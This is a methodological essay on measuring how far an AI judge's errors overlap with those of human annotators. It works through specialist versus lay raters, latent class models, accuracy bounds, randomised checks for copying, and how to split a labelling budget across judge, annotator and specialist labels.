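Every figure for GPT-4 is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the researchers compared it with each group's overall choice on the 25 questions in each field. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as a specialist changed its agreement with each group by one question per field. The gap between specialists and lay users is 4 questions in dietetics and 5 in mental health. Szymanski and colleagues report that this gap is highly significant, but its significance is only borderline if each of the 50 questions counts once.

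The figures also allow a rough test of independence. If the specialists' choices are correct, GPT-4 is right on 31 of the 50 questions, or 62%. Lay users whose errors were independent of GPT-4's could then agree with it at most 62% of the time, and only if they made no mistakes, because mistakes would lose them more matches on the questions GPT-4 got right than they gained on the ones it got wrong. The lay users actually agreed with it on 80%. They differed from GPT-4 on only 10 questions, so they must have made the same choice as GPT-4 on at least 9 of the 19 it got wrong. Lay reference labels would have hidden those errors, and perhaps all 19.

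The written explanations suggest what the specialists noticed. Dietitians objected to false or harmful advice, and one complained that a reply didn't warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often missed such problems and praised replies for being detailed. Psychologists sometimes preferred the shorter reply because a long list of symptoms can worry a patient. We can't tell whether detail also swayed the lay users, because the study analysed only the explanations from GPT-4 and the specialists.

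Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's judgments align more with lay users' than with specialists' because developers tune models on lay people's ratings. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if GPT-4 and the lay users both lacked the specialists' knowledge. Either explanation supports recruiting raters with expertise the judge lacks.

A model can do well on common tests and still fall short of an employer's standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

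This doesn't show how much the choice of graders matters, because the index and the work tasks may measure different abilities. To isolate the graders' effect, Epoch would need to have its own staff, an AI judge and outside annotators grade the same pieces of work.

### Specialists make mistakes too

Two dietitians in the study by Szymanski and colleagues disagreed on a quarter of the questions, even though there were only two replies to choose from. If there was always a right choice and each dietitian erred independently at the same rate e, then

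2 × e × (1 − e) = 0.25, so e ≈ 0.15

Each dietitian would be wrong about 15% of the time, and more often if they made some of the same errors. Some of the disagreement could also come from differences in taste, since "better" covers tone as well as accuracy.

High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels either. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used an in-house team trained on their guidelines, with three people rating every answer. The team's labels matched those of a more experienced team 91% of the time, and all three raters agreed in 81% of cases. But Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. Most of the answers were good, so raters could agree often without telling good answers from bad ones. Three people who each marked a random 93% of answers as good would all agree about 80% of the time.

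In some fields, specialists are too inconsistent to serve as a reference without correction. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied ratings of classroom teaching, where even expert raters had very low reliability. Some AI models looked better than human raters by the usual measures. Hardy then accounted for the unreliable labels and found that the models relied on misleading patterns and that both models and people had racial biases. The raters' expertise in teaching evidently didn't protect them from a bias that the models shared.

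A team should choose specialists according to the errors it wants to catch. A pharmacist is well suited to checking doses, but has no special advantage in spotting a false date or resisting a stereotype. Giving her several minutes and access to reference works may matter as much as her training, because even a specialist can miss errors when skimming.

### Texts that are hard for everyone

Some items mislead or divide people regardless of their background. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a passage is about taxes or uses moral rhetoric. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled 100 texts from each study without discussing them. Thirteen AI models labelled the same texts using the same instructions, and 165 crowdworkers labelled 20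 texts from each study.

On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61 among the students and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between the students and each model except the oldest. On the other seven tasks, alpha was 0.28 among the students and 0.29 to 0.44 between the students and those models. The students had no training in the tasks, so a professional coding team would probably have agreed more.

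On the more reliable tasks, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 8% of the time when all three students had agreed, and 25% of the time when the students had split. The crowdworkers also disagreed more on the texts that had divided the students. From this, Nakamura and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and unclear rules, and that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence over a model's.

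The study can't show whether the models and the students made the same mistakes, because it doesn't treat any label as correct. A text can divide both groups without leading them to the same wrong answer. But difficulty alone is enough to make errors dependent across a set of texts. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 texts are easy and 200 are hard, and that every text has a right answer. The judge and the annotators each mislabel 2% of the easy texts and 40% of the hard ones. On any given text, an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely.

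| Of 1,000 texts | Usual annotators | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Human errors on hard texts | 40% | 10% |
| Total human errors | 96 | 36 |
| Errors shared with the judge | 32 | 8 |
| Shared errors expected if independent | 9 | 3 |
| Correlation between errors | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The usual annotators share 32 errors with the judge, more than three times the number expected if the errors were independent. Specialists who mislabel only 10% of the hard texts share 8, which is still more than twice the number expected under independence. The improvement comes from the specialists' accuracy. A pool from another country that was as inaccurate as the usual annotators would also share 32 errors if it found the same texts hard.

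Clearer instructions can help when the rules are the problem. For one of the 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues wrote sharper definitions and explained how to treat mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also agreed with the students more, although two small models did worse. But instructions that both people and the judge follow can also cause shared errors. If the rule book wrongly counts every mention of a budget as a mention of taxes, a careful annotator and a careful judge will both make that mistake.

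### Noise that looks like independence

A team looking for raters unlike its judge may end up with careless ones, since careless raters also disagree with the judge often. In the political science tasks, crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the newer models did, which suggests that many of the crowdworkers' labels were noise.

Noise can mislead a team by making annotators' errors look independent of the judge's, as the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot answers shows. In the version with shared errors, the annotators make 100 mistakes, the judge shares 57 of them, and the two agree on 82.4% of answers. If the annotators get tired and choose a fifth of their labels by coin toss, agreement falls to 75.9%, close to the 74.8% for annotators whose errors are independent of the judge's. But the tired annotators make 180 mistakes instead of 100, and they share about 65 of them with the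 judge, up from 57.

The coin tosses are independent of the judge. They replace some labels that shared its errors, but they also match some of its mistakes by chance. The covariance between human and judge errors falls by only a fifth, from 0.038 to about 0.030, while the number of human errors nearly doubles. Low agreement with the judge is therefore a poor reason to choose a pool. A better reason is that its raters correct the judge on items whose true label the team has established by other means. Crowdworkers who secretly use chatbots create the opposite problem, since their labels may agree with the judge for reasons unrelated to their own judgement.

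### When a new pool changes the question

When the label is a matter of opinion, changing the pool of raters changes what the study measures. In two large datasets, people from different groups gave systematically different ratings. For DICES (Lora Aroyo and colleagues, 2023), large and varied groups of people in the United States and India rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations. For PRISM (Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 AI models and rated their replies.

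Neither dataset shows that raters from another country would make different mistakes about facts, because ratings of safety and preference can't be checked against an answer key. Local knowledge should help with some factual questions, since someone in Nairobi is more likely than someone in Ohio to notice a wrong date in Kenyan history, but it is unlikely to help much with a faulty chemistry calculation.

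On questions of opinion, a correction can replace one group's view with another's without removing any error. Suppose that people in country A find 30% of a set of messages offensive, people in country B find 20% offensive, and a judge trained on ratings from country A marks 30% as offensive. If a team corrects the judge with labels from country B, the estimate moves to 20%. The judge then appears to have a bias of 10 percentage points, although its estimate was accurate for country A.

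The team should therefore decide whose opinion it wants before it recruits anyone. If 70% of a platform's users live in country A and 30% in country B, the share of messages that an average user finds offensive is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 20% = 27%. The team can recruit from both countries and weight the labels in those proportions. It should not leave out people from country A just because the judge learned from people like them, since the labels would then represent a different set of users.

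When a task combines fact and opinion, the team can assign each part to a different pool of raters. Szymanski and colleagues asked which reply was better overall and, separately, about accuracy and clarity. Dietitians are the right people to judge whether a meal plan is safe for someone with diabetes, but patients may be better able to say whether they understand it. A single overall rating from either group would mix a judgement that group is qualified to make with one the other group should make.

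Several labels can be defensible even within one group, and Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when this happens. If 300 of 1,000 messages are clearly offensive and 150 are ambiguous, the share of offensive messages lies between 30% and 45%, depending on how one counts the ambiguous ones. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on which pool settled the ambiguous cases.

### Choosing a pool when the training raters are unknown

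To recruit people unlike the judge's training raters, a team needs to know who those raters were. Developers have sometimes described them. In 2022, OpenAI reported that about 40 contractors, mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, had provided the ratings and example answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. But that description covers only one model and one stage of its training. Companies also build judges on other companies' models. Perplexity's Decider, one of the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, is a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen, so it may have inherited preferences from raters Perplexity didn't choose. Developers also use AI judges to provide training rewards, so human raters' preferences can reach a model indirectly, through another judge.

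Comparing the judge with several pools of raters gives some indirect evidence of whose ratings it learned from. If it agrees with lay users much more than with specialists, as GPT-4 did, its training ratings may have come from lay people. But the GPT-4 case showed that the judge and the lay users may agree only because they lack the same knowledge. Close agreement with one country's raters is ambiguous too, because the judge could have learned their views from websites instead of from ratings.

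For choosing annotators, the team needs to know which mistakes the judge makes now, and it can test that directly. It could take 200 answers with known errors and write each one in a plain version and a confident version with the same content. It would show each annotator one version of each answer, chosen at random, and have the judge grade both. The results might look like this:

| False answers accepted | Plain version | Confident version |
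|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25% | 40% |
| Lay annotators | 10% | 25% |
| Specialists | 10% | 12% |

A test with only plain answers would not distinguish the lay annotators from the specialists, because both pools do equally well on them. The confident versions mislead the lay annotators as much as they mislead the judge, while the specialists nearly ignore the tone. The team can repeat the test with length, bold text or the name of a famous university, without knowing how the judge was trained. The test covers only the cues the team thinks to vary, and the team has to rerun it when it changes its judge.

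## Measuring the dependence that remains

A team that hides the judge's verdicts, supervises its annotators and recruits them carefully still doesn't know how many errors the annotators share with the judge. The rate at which they agree with the judge doesn't measure this, because matching labels can both be right or both be wrong.

In the running example with shared errors, the annotators mislabel 100 of 1,000 answers and agree with the judge on 82.4%. The judge is right on 81% of answers and repeats 57 of the annotators' mistakes. A judge that was right on 90.5% of answers and erred independently of the annotators would agree with them at the same rate.

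### Tests built on agreement

More elaborate agreement tests have the same limit. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of whether an AI judge can replace a human annotator. The test draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the judge's label, and compares agreement among the three labels before and after. The judge passes if the swap very probably raises disagreement by less than a tenth.

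In simulations with 200 items whose true labels were known, judges that were less noisy than the annotators passed the test in 98% of runs, and noisier judges passed in 1%. The judge and the annotators were then given a common bias. One wrong label was picked in advance for each item, and anyone who erred on that item chose this label half the time. The pass rates were almost the same as before, at 100% for the less noisy judges and 2% for the noisier ones.

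The test can't detect the common bias because it only compares agreement among the humans with agreement between the humans and the judge, and the bias raises both. When only the humans had the bias, the less noisy judges passed in 91% of runs, so sharing the humans' bias made a good judge more likely to pass. The test still rejected nearly all the noisier judges, as intended. On a set of photographs with known labels, it also gave the right result for 44 of 45 combinations of model and prompt. But Omar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect errors the judge shares with the annotators.

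Asking more people to check the same label doesn't help if the same cue misleads them all. *JABER* proves this for a simple model of reviewing. Suppose a reviewer approves a correct label 75% of the time and a wrong one 25% of the time, which are odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. If reviewers are susceptible to a confident tone, it multiplies the odds of approval by nine. The odds of approving a wrong label then rise to 3 to 1, the same as for a correct label without the bias. No number of reviews can therefore distinguish a correct label judged by unbiased reviewers from a wrong label judged by biased ones.

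If the team is 70% sure at the start that the label is correct and thinks there is a 30% chance that reviewers are susceptible, its confidence should settle at

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 84%

even after a thousand reviews. A team that treated the reviews as independent would become almost certain of a wrong label. The two explanations match exactly only at one strength of bias, but close to that strength each review still carries very little information.

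A different kind of evidence can distinguish them. Suppose a specialist who labels the item from scratch is right 90% of the time. Her odds of confirming a wrong label are then 1 to 9, and the same ninefold bias raises them only to even. She would confirm a wrong label 50% of the time with that bias and a correct label 90% of the time without it, so a few such labels would usually be enough.

A team that knows how strongly errors correlate can express the loss as an *effective number of independent votes*. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses the formula

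effective votes = number of votes / (1 + (number of votes − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or 2.6. For human annotators, the figure was between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets. In the running example with shared errors, the judge's errors correlate with the annotators' at about 0.32 over all answers, so their two labels count as about 1.5 votes.

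The formula requires the correlation between errors, which can't be calculated from agreement alone. The nine-judge study counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. A mistake that the judges shared with most people therefore counted as correct, so the judges may have had even less independent information about the truth than the figure suggests.

### Showing the verdict to a random half

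A randomised experiment can measure copying. The team draws a random set of answers and randomly assigns its annotators to two arms. Both arms label the same answers, but only one sees the judge's verdicts. If annotators copy equally often on every answer, the share of labels they copied can be calculated from the rise in agreement with the judge, as for the TREC assessors. The TREC estimate was uncertain because its two conditions used different topics, whereas here the answers are the same and the annotators in the two arms differ only by chance.

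It helps to compare the arms separately for answers the judge accepted and answers it rejected. In the example with independent errors, annotators who can't see the verdicts accept 77% of the answers the judge accepted and 28% of those it rejected. If seeing the verdicts raised the first figure to 90% and left the second at 28%, annotators would be deferring to the judge's approvals but not its rejections. They would then accept 66% of all answers, although only 60% are correct.

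Detecting a low rate of copying takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a copying rate of 30%, the team needs about 450 labels in each arm, and for a rate of 10% it needs about 4,500. These numbers assume that the labels are independent of one another. Each annotator should stay in one arm, because someone who has read dozens of the judge's verdicts may start to apply its standards even to answers shown without verdicts. Differences between annotators then add noise to the comparison between arms, so each arm needs many annotators as well as many labels.

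The team could look for hidden chatbot use in the same way, by randomly assigning half its annotators to a supervised room and half to work at home. If the labels made at home agreed with the judge more often, chatbot use would be a likely reason. If the supervised labels agreed more often, the result would be harder to interpret, since supervision may make people more careful, and careful annotators tend to agree more with a good judge.

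If the arms didn't differ, that would suggest that annotators don't copy the judge, but their errors could still depend on the judge's. For example, a confident tone can mislead both the annotators and the judge. Because that tone is present in both arms, comparing them doesn't reveal the mistakes it causes. To detect those mistakes, the team would have to randomise the tone itself, as in the test with plain and confident versions of the same answer. It can do this only for cues it has thought of.

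### Counting shared errors where the truth is known

The team can count shared errors directly, whatever their cause, on a subset of items whose correct labels are nearly certain. It draws a random sample of answers and establishes which are correct, for instance by looking up every claim. Then, separately for the correct and the wrong answers, it records how often the annotators err, how often the judge errs and how often both err on the same answer. These three rates are enough to calculate the covariance of the errors in each group.

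In the running example, among 100 wrong answers, the annotators would accept about 10 and the judge about 25. They would both accept 2 or 3 of these answers if their errors were independent, and 7 or 8 if they shared errors. The example's correlation of 0.38 between their errors would be distinguishable from zero, since the margin of error with 100 answers is about 0.2 either way. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 would require about 800 answers in each group.

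Combining correct and wrong answers can create a correlation between the annotators' errors and the judge's that exists in neither group. Suppose half the answers are correct. The annotators err on 2% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and the judge errs on 5% and 40%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the overall correlation is 0.16, because both the annotators and the judge are more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one.

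The truth has to be nearly certain because mistakes in it look like shared errors. When it is wrong and both the judge and the annotator are right, the team counts an error for each of them. If errors in the running example were independent but the team got the truth wrong on a random 2% of answers, it would find a correlation between the judge's and annotator's errors of about 0.06 among the answers it considered correct and 0.09 among those it considered wrong. Mistakes in the truth have the opposite effect when the reviewer who establishes it is misled by the same cue as the judge and the annotator, because the team then misses the errors all three share.

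*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also describes a test of whether hard items alone explain a correlation. The test sorts the 1,000 items into three bands by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed about them, then randomly reassigns each judge's errors to other items in the same band. This keeps the number of errors per band but removes any tendency for judges to err on the same items. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty as measured by the bands explained little of it. Three bands are a crude measure, though, because some items within a band are harder than others.

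A team can do the same with its annotators and its judge. If most of the correlation remains after the shuffle, the team should read the answers that both got wrong and look for a common feature. A correlation measured on questions about dates may not hold for questions about the quality of an argument.

### Inferring error rates without the truth

When a team can't establish the truth for any item, it can collect several labels for each one and fit a *latent class model*. The model treats the truth as unknown and estimates the accuracy and error rates that best reproduce how often each combination of labels occurs. This works only if the combinations contain enough information to determine all the unknowns.

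The accuracy and the error rates are unknown. Each pair of labellers that may share errors adds two more unknowns, a covariance among correct answers and another among wrong ones.

| Labels per item | Free frequencies | Unknowns with independent errors | Unknowns if one pair shares errors | Unknowns if every pair may share errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 21 |
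| 5 | 31 | 11 | 13 | 31 |

With three labels, the team can solve the model only by assuming that all errors are independent, which is the assumption it wanted to test. With four, it can generally let the judge and the annotator share errors, provided that the other two labels err independently of that pair and of each other. For a computer program, the four labels could be the judge's verdict, a maintainer's opinion, the result of unit tests and a record of later crashes. The team must also assume that the labellers do better than chance, since otherwise it can't tell from the model which group of answers is correct. Having at least as many frequencies as unknowns is necessary but doesn't guarantee a single solution.

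Extra labels also don't reveal which pair shares errors. Subtil and colleagues report a finding by Albert and Dodd that models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the same data equally well and still give different accuracy estimates. In the running example with shared errors, wrongly assuming independence puts the judge's sensitivity at 0.93 instead of 0.85, even when the team knows its annotators' error rates. The model that assumes independence and one with the right covariances both reproduce the observed table exactly, so the team can't use fit to choose between them.

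In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) used a simulation to test how much the choice matters. They generated results for 500 people and five medical tests, four of which worked in similar ways and could share errors. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of four patterns of dependence and analysed the data with several models. Models that wrongly assumed independence gave biased error rates, and their intervals missed the true values too often. Allowing for dependence that didn't exist reduced precision only slightly, so Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for it even when researchers aren't sure it is there.

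This is good advice for AI evaluation too, but the models in the simulation had a considerable advantage because they were set up with correct information about which four tests might share errors and which one was independent of them. A team with a judge and several annotators would have to guess which of them might share errors. If it guessed wrong, Albert and Dodd's finding suggests that the team might not be able to detect the mistake from the data.

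The team also cannot get the extra labels by asking the same judge several times. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten ratings per item from each of seven open models. On a benchmark with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When a latent class model treated the ratings as independent, its 95% interval for the rate of false approvals did not contain the value computed from human labels in any of 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset.

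Zhang and Martinez improved the results by adding the correlation between repeated ratings as a fourth unknown. Three ratings per item are enough if the correlation is known. If it isn't, five are generally enough, but four can leave two solutions that fit equally well. On the balanced benchmark, the new model's 95% intervals for the share of correct answers and the rate of false approvals contained the human-based values 90% of the time. The correlation measures how consistently one AI model repeats its ratings, not how often it makes the same mistakes as people.

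The model may also fail to separate correct items from wrong ones, because it sorts items into whichever two groups explain the pattern of labels. If a confident tone sways every labeller strongly enough, those groups may be "confident" and "hesitant". Adding labels made in different ways reduces this risk more than adding more labels of the same kind.

### Bounding the judge's accuracy

A team that knows its annotators' error rate but nothing about the dependence can still calculate a range for the judge's accuracy. With two possible labels, the judge is right in two situations. One is when it agrees with an annotator who is right, which happens on the share of answers where they agree minus the share both get wrong. The other is when it disagrees with an annotator who is wrong, which happens on the human error rate minus the share both get wrong. Adding the two gives

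judge's accuracy = agreement rate + human error rate − 2 × share both get wrong

The share of items that the human and the judge both get wrong is between zero and the human error rate. The judge's accuracy can therefore differ from the agreement rate by at most the human error rate. With an agreement rate of 0.824 and a human error rate of 0.10, the judge's accuracy is between 0.724 and 0.924. In the example, the share both get wrong is 0.057, so the judge's true accuracy is 0.824 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.057 = 0.81.

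If the judge repeats the annotators' errors more often than not, the share both get wrong is at least half the human error rate, so the last two terms add up to zero or less and the upper limit falls to 0.824. Agreement with the annotators then cannot understate the judge's accuracy. This assumption is reasonable if the team has seen the same cues mislead both the judge and the annotators, but it would be false in the example with independent errors.

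Only more accurate annotators can narrow the range. With 500 labels, the agreement rate has a margin of error of about 3 points. Collecting 50,000 labels would nearly eliminate that error, but the range would still be 20 points wide. If the team knows the human error rate only roughly, it should use the highest plausible value.

*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) derives the narrowest possible ranges for sensitivity and specificity separately. In the running example with shared errors, its formulas put the judge's sensitivity between 0.78 and 0.945 and its specificity between 0.64 and 0.89. If the judge repeats more than half of the human errors, both on correct answers and on wrong ones, the upper limits fall to 0.86 for sensitivity and 0.77 for specificity.

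The two rates aren't free to vary separately. The team knows how many answers the judge accepts overall, so a higher sensitivity means that more of those acceptances were correct and fewer were mistakes, and the specificity must be higher too. This matters when the team uses the rates on a new system. Suppose the judge accepts 73% of the new system's answers:

| What the team assumes | New system's accuracy by the Rogan-Gladen formula |
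|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity can each take any value in their ranges | 63% to 93% |
| They rise and fall together | 74% to 89% |
| They do so, and the judge repeats human errors more often than not | 79% to 89% |

All three ranges contain the true accuracy of 80%, but ignoring the link between the two rates would make the range twice as wide as necessary.

Obradović applied his method to BinaxNOW, a widely used rapid antigen test for COVID-19. The manufacturer's study compared it with PCR, a laboratory test that itself misses some infections. In that comparison, BinaxNOW seemed to miss 8.3% of infections in the interim results and 15.4% in the final ones. Obradović assumed that PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. He also assumed that BinaxNOW is more likely than not to miss an infection that PCR misses, because both tests will usually miss an infection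 if the swab picked up no virus. Under these assumptions, the true miss rate lies between 20% and 23.9%.

The miss rate is at its upper limit if BinaxNOW finds none of the infections that PCR misses. PCR finds 90% of all infections, and by the final figure BinaxNOW finds 84.6% of those, or 76.1% of all infections, so it would miss 23.9%. The range is narrow because few people tested positive on BinaxNOW and negative on PCR, so BinaxNOW can't have found many infections that PCR missed. Both published miss rates are below the range, and the test may have fallen short of the 80% sensitivity that the FDA required.

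These bounds are estimates from a sample, and they depend on the 90% figure for PCR. A team evaluating an AI judge needs a comparable figure for its annotators, which it can get from answers already known to be right or wrong. With enough of those answers, it could directly count the errors that the annotators and the judge share. The bounds are most useful when the team has a trustworthy estimate of its annotators' error rate but never recorded which of those errors the judge also made.

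### Reading the agreement of seven raters

Mao's astronomy study shows how little we can learn from agreement alone. Mao, a professional annotation team and five AI models labelled the same 90 research questions, choosing among four labels such as "answered" and "not addressed". The kappa between Mao and the annotation team was only 0.17. The models' kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.71 with one another and from −0.03 to 0.26 with the humans.

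The models might agree with one another because they read the papers more accurately than the humans or because they make the same mistakes, and kappa can't distinguish between the two. The highest kappa, 0.71 between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, might also be high because both models rarely used "answered". They used it for only 4 and 2 of the 90 questions, respectively, while GPT-4.1 used it for 25. Two raters who both avoid a label will often agree, however well they understood the papers. But Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used all four labels and still had a kappa of 0.60, so avoiding a label doesn't explain every high figure.

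The humans gave the same label to at most 44% of the questions. If each question has one right label, at least one human was wrong on at least 56% of them, and the humans' average error rate was at least 28%. A model's accuracy could then be anywhere within 28 points of its average agreement with the humans, which is too wide a range to be useful. Mao blames the low agreement on the label definitions. If that is right, some questions may have no single right label. Omar and colleagues advise against using their replacement test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that labels at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

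A latent class model wouldn't fix the comparison. A version that assumes independent errors would probably put the truth close to the five AI models' consensus, because they agree with one another most, and so rate the humans as poor annotators. Allowing the AI models to share errors could raise the humans' estimated accuracy. With 90 questions, both versions might well fit the data.

Another of Mao's checks comes closer to measuring errors. He gave GPT-4.1 each question with papers retrieved for a different question, so the right label was almost always "not addressed". GPT-4.1 still reported that the papers engaged with the question in 18 of 90 cases, compared with 67 of 90 when it had the right papers. If the humans and the other models labelled the same mismatched pairs, Mao could count how often they were wrong about the same ones, at least for this kind of error.

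## What independence costs and how to divide a budget

Independent labels usually cost more than ordinary ones. A team may also have to wait longer, settle for fewer labels, leave out some kinds of task or withhold information that annotators need.

### The price of a usable label

Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, reports unusually detailed prices for labeling whether "they" in a Reddit comment means a group, anyone of a certain kind or one specific person. Prolific crowdworkers who said they had English language skills cost $40.98 per 100 labels. Hartmann discarded the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. Local students with good results in linguistics cost $68.75.

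It is unclear whether the students were the better bargain. Hartmann's filter removed people who did badly on comments that required context, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. It kept 18 crowdworkers but only 2 of the 7 students, and the $68.75 leaves out the cost of the other 5. Including that cost, as the crowdworker figure does, the students would cost about $241 per 100 usable labels. Without the filter, students were right on 80.8% of comments and crowdworkers on 68.5%, but with so few students that difference could be chance. At those accuracy rates, 100 correct labels cost $59.82 from crowdworkers and $85.13 from students. The filter also needs known answers, so a team has to buy some trustworthy labels before it can tell which of the others are usable.

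Published prices per label for specialists such as pharmacists are hard to find, but a team can estimate one from the hourly fee and the time per item. For example, a specialist who charges $120 an hour and spends five minutes on each answer costs $10 per label. Time can matter as much as the fee. The ImageNet experts took about 13 times as long over each image as the crowdworkers, so at the same hourly pay their labels would have cost about 13 times as much.

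The other drawbacks depend on the design. Hartmann's annotators needed one to two hours per 100 labels, so one person would take four to eight working days to produce 3,000. Some outcome labels take years. AI suggestions don't reliably speed up interpretive work, so a team may lose little time by withholding them. Unit tests are easy to run once someone has written them, but a team that relies on them learns nothing about tasks without tests.

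Precautions can also remove context that annotators need. In one of Hartmann's comments, the writer complains that "them" posts on social media but ignores a personal email. Only an earlier comment in the thread shows that "them" is a single artist. A locked browser that blocks chatbots would also block that thread, unless the team copies it into the form.

Besides providing labels, independent annotators can reveal flaws in the instructions. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many annotators chose the category for anyone of a certain kind. Their comments persuaded Hartmann that the definitions were inconsistent and needed revision. The AI models tended to apply the instructions as written, so their labels alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

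### When more labels beat better ones

Suppose a team has $3,000 to estimate the accuracy of a chatbot that is right about 60% of the time. If a label costs $1 from an ordinary annotator and $10 from a specialist who makes no mistakes, the team can buy 3,000 ordinary labels or 300 specialist ones. The standard error, which is the typical size of an estimate's random error, is √(0.24/300), or 2.8 percentage points, for the specialist labels. It is 0.9 points for the ordinary labels, but that doesn't include any error from bias.

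Squared bias and squared standard error add up to the mean squared error. The ordinary labels therefore win if

bias² < 0.24/300 − 0.24/3,000

which means a bias below about 2.7 points. In the running example, annotators understate the first chatbot's accuracy by 2 points, so the ordinary labels win, with a typical error of 2.2 points. They overstate the persuasive second chatbot's accuracy by 4 points, and there the specialists win.

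The break-even point falls as the budget grows, because more labels reduce random error but not bias.

| Budget | Ordinary labels | Specialist labels | Break-even bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 300 | 30 | 8.5 points |
| $3,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 2.7 points |
| $30,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 0.8 points |

A small study can therefore tolerate more annotator bias than a large one. But even at the break-even point, the ordinary labels give a misleading confidence interval. With $3,000 and a bias of 2.7 points, their 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 15% of the time, because it is narrow and centred on the wrong value. The interval from the specialists' labels is three times as wide and contains the true accuracy 95% of the time.

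The team also can't apply the rule without knowing the bias, and to measure that it needs some independent labels.

### A design with three levels

The team can combine both kinds of human label with a judge. The judge labels every answer. Ordinary annotators label a random sample of those answers, and specialists label a random part of the annotators' sample, without seeing any earlier label. Then

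estimated accuracy = judge's rate on all answers + average of (annotator − judge) on the annotators' sample + average of (specialist − annotator) on the specialists' sample

For the first chatbot, this gives 0.61 − 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.60. The annotators correct the judge, and the specialists then correct the 2-point error that prediction-powered inference alone would leave.

Let N be the number of judge labels, m the number of annotator labels and n the number of specialist labels. Let v be the variance of the specialist's label, a the variance of (specialist − annotator) and j the variance of (specialist − judge). Then

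variance of the estimate = a/n + (j − a)/m + (v − j)/N

When the labels are "right" and "wrong", a and j are close to the error rates of the annotators and the judge, here 0.10 and 0.19, while v is 0.24. The agreement between the annotators and the judge cancels out of the formula when the samples are nested in this way, so errors they share can't make the estimate look more precise as long as the specialists don't make the same errors.

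To minimise the variance for a given budget, the team should choose

n/m = √( a/(j − a) × price of annotator label / price of specialist label )

Because of the square root, the best ratio here is about one specialist label to three annotator labels, even though a specialist's label costs ten times as much. If, for example, the judge costs one cent per answer and labels 10,000 answers, the remaining $2,900 pays for about 223 specialist labels and 670 annotator labels. The table compares this design with simpler ones at the same total cost. Its typical errors are in percentage points and include bias.

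| How the team spends $3,000 | First chatbot | Persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 annotator labels | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 300 specialist labels | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 290 specialist and 10,000 judge labels | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 218 specialist and 820 annotator labels | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 223 specialist, 670 annotator and 10,000 judge labels | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The gain over specialists alone is modest for the first chatbot and almost nothing for the second, whose style makes the annotators less accurate. The gain is larger when specialists are expensive. At $50 per specialist label, the design would reduce the typical error for the first chatbot from 6.3 points to 4.7.

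A team has more reason to buy specialist labels when it compares chatbots. If it spent $3,000 on each and used only annotators, it would almost always find a significant gap between these two equally accurate systems, because the false gap is 6 points and its standard error is only 1.3. The three-level design gives an average gap of zero, with a standard error of 3.7. It needs separate specialist labels for each chatbot because the annotators' bias differs between them.

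### Choosing the sample sizes in practice

Simulation researchers have long faced the same problem, because they can run an accurate model only a few times but a crude one many times. *Extensions to Multifidelity Monte Carlo Methods for Simulations of Chaotic Systems* (2021) describes a related rule, which sets the number of runs at each level based on the variance of the difference between neighbouring models and the computation needed to evaluate that difference. *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (2026) adds a condition equivalent to requiring at least as many samples at levels that need less computation as at levels that need more.

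A team should drop any level that fails this test. In the three-level design, ordinary annotators don't help as an intermediate step if they make more mistakes than the judge, because j − a is then negative. This can happen with current models. In Hartmann's study, the best AI model was right on 94.5% of comments, and a majority vote of 48 people was right on 86.2%. A team whose judge makes fewer mistakes than its annotators should have specialists correct the judge directly.

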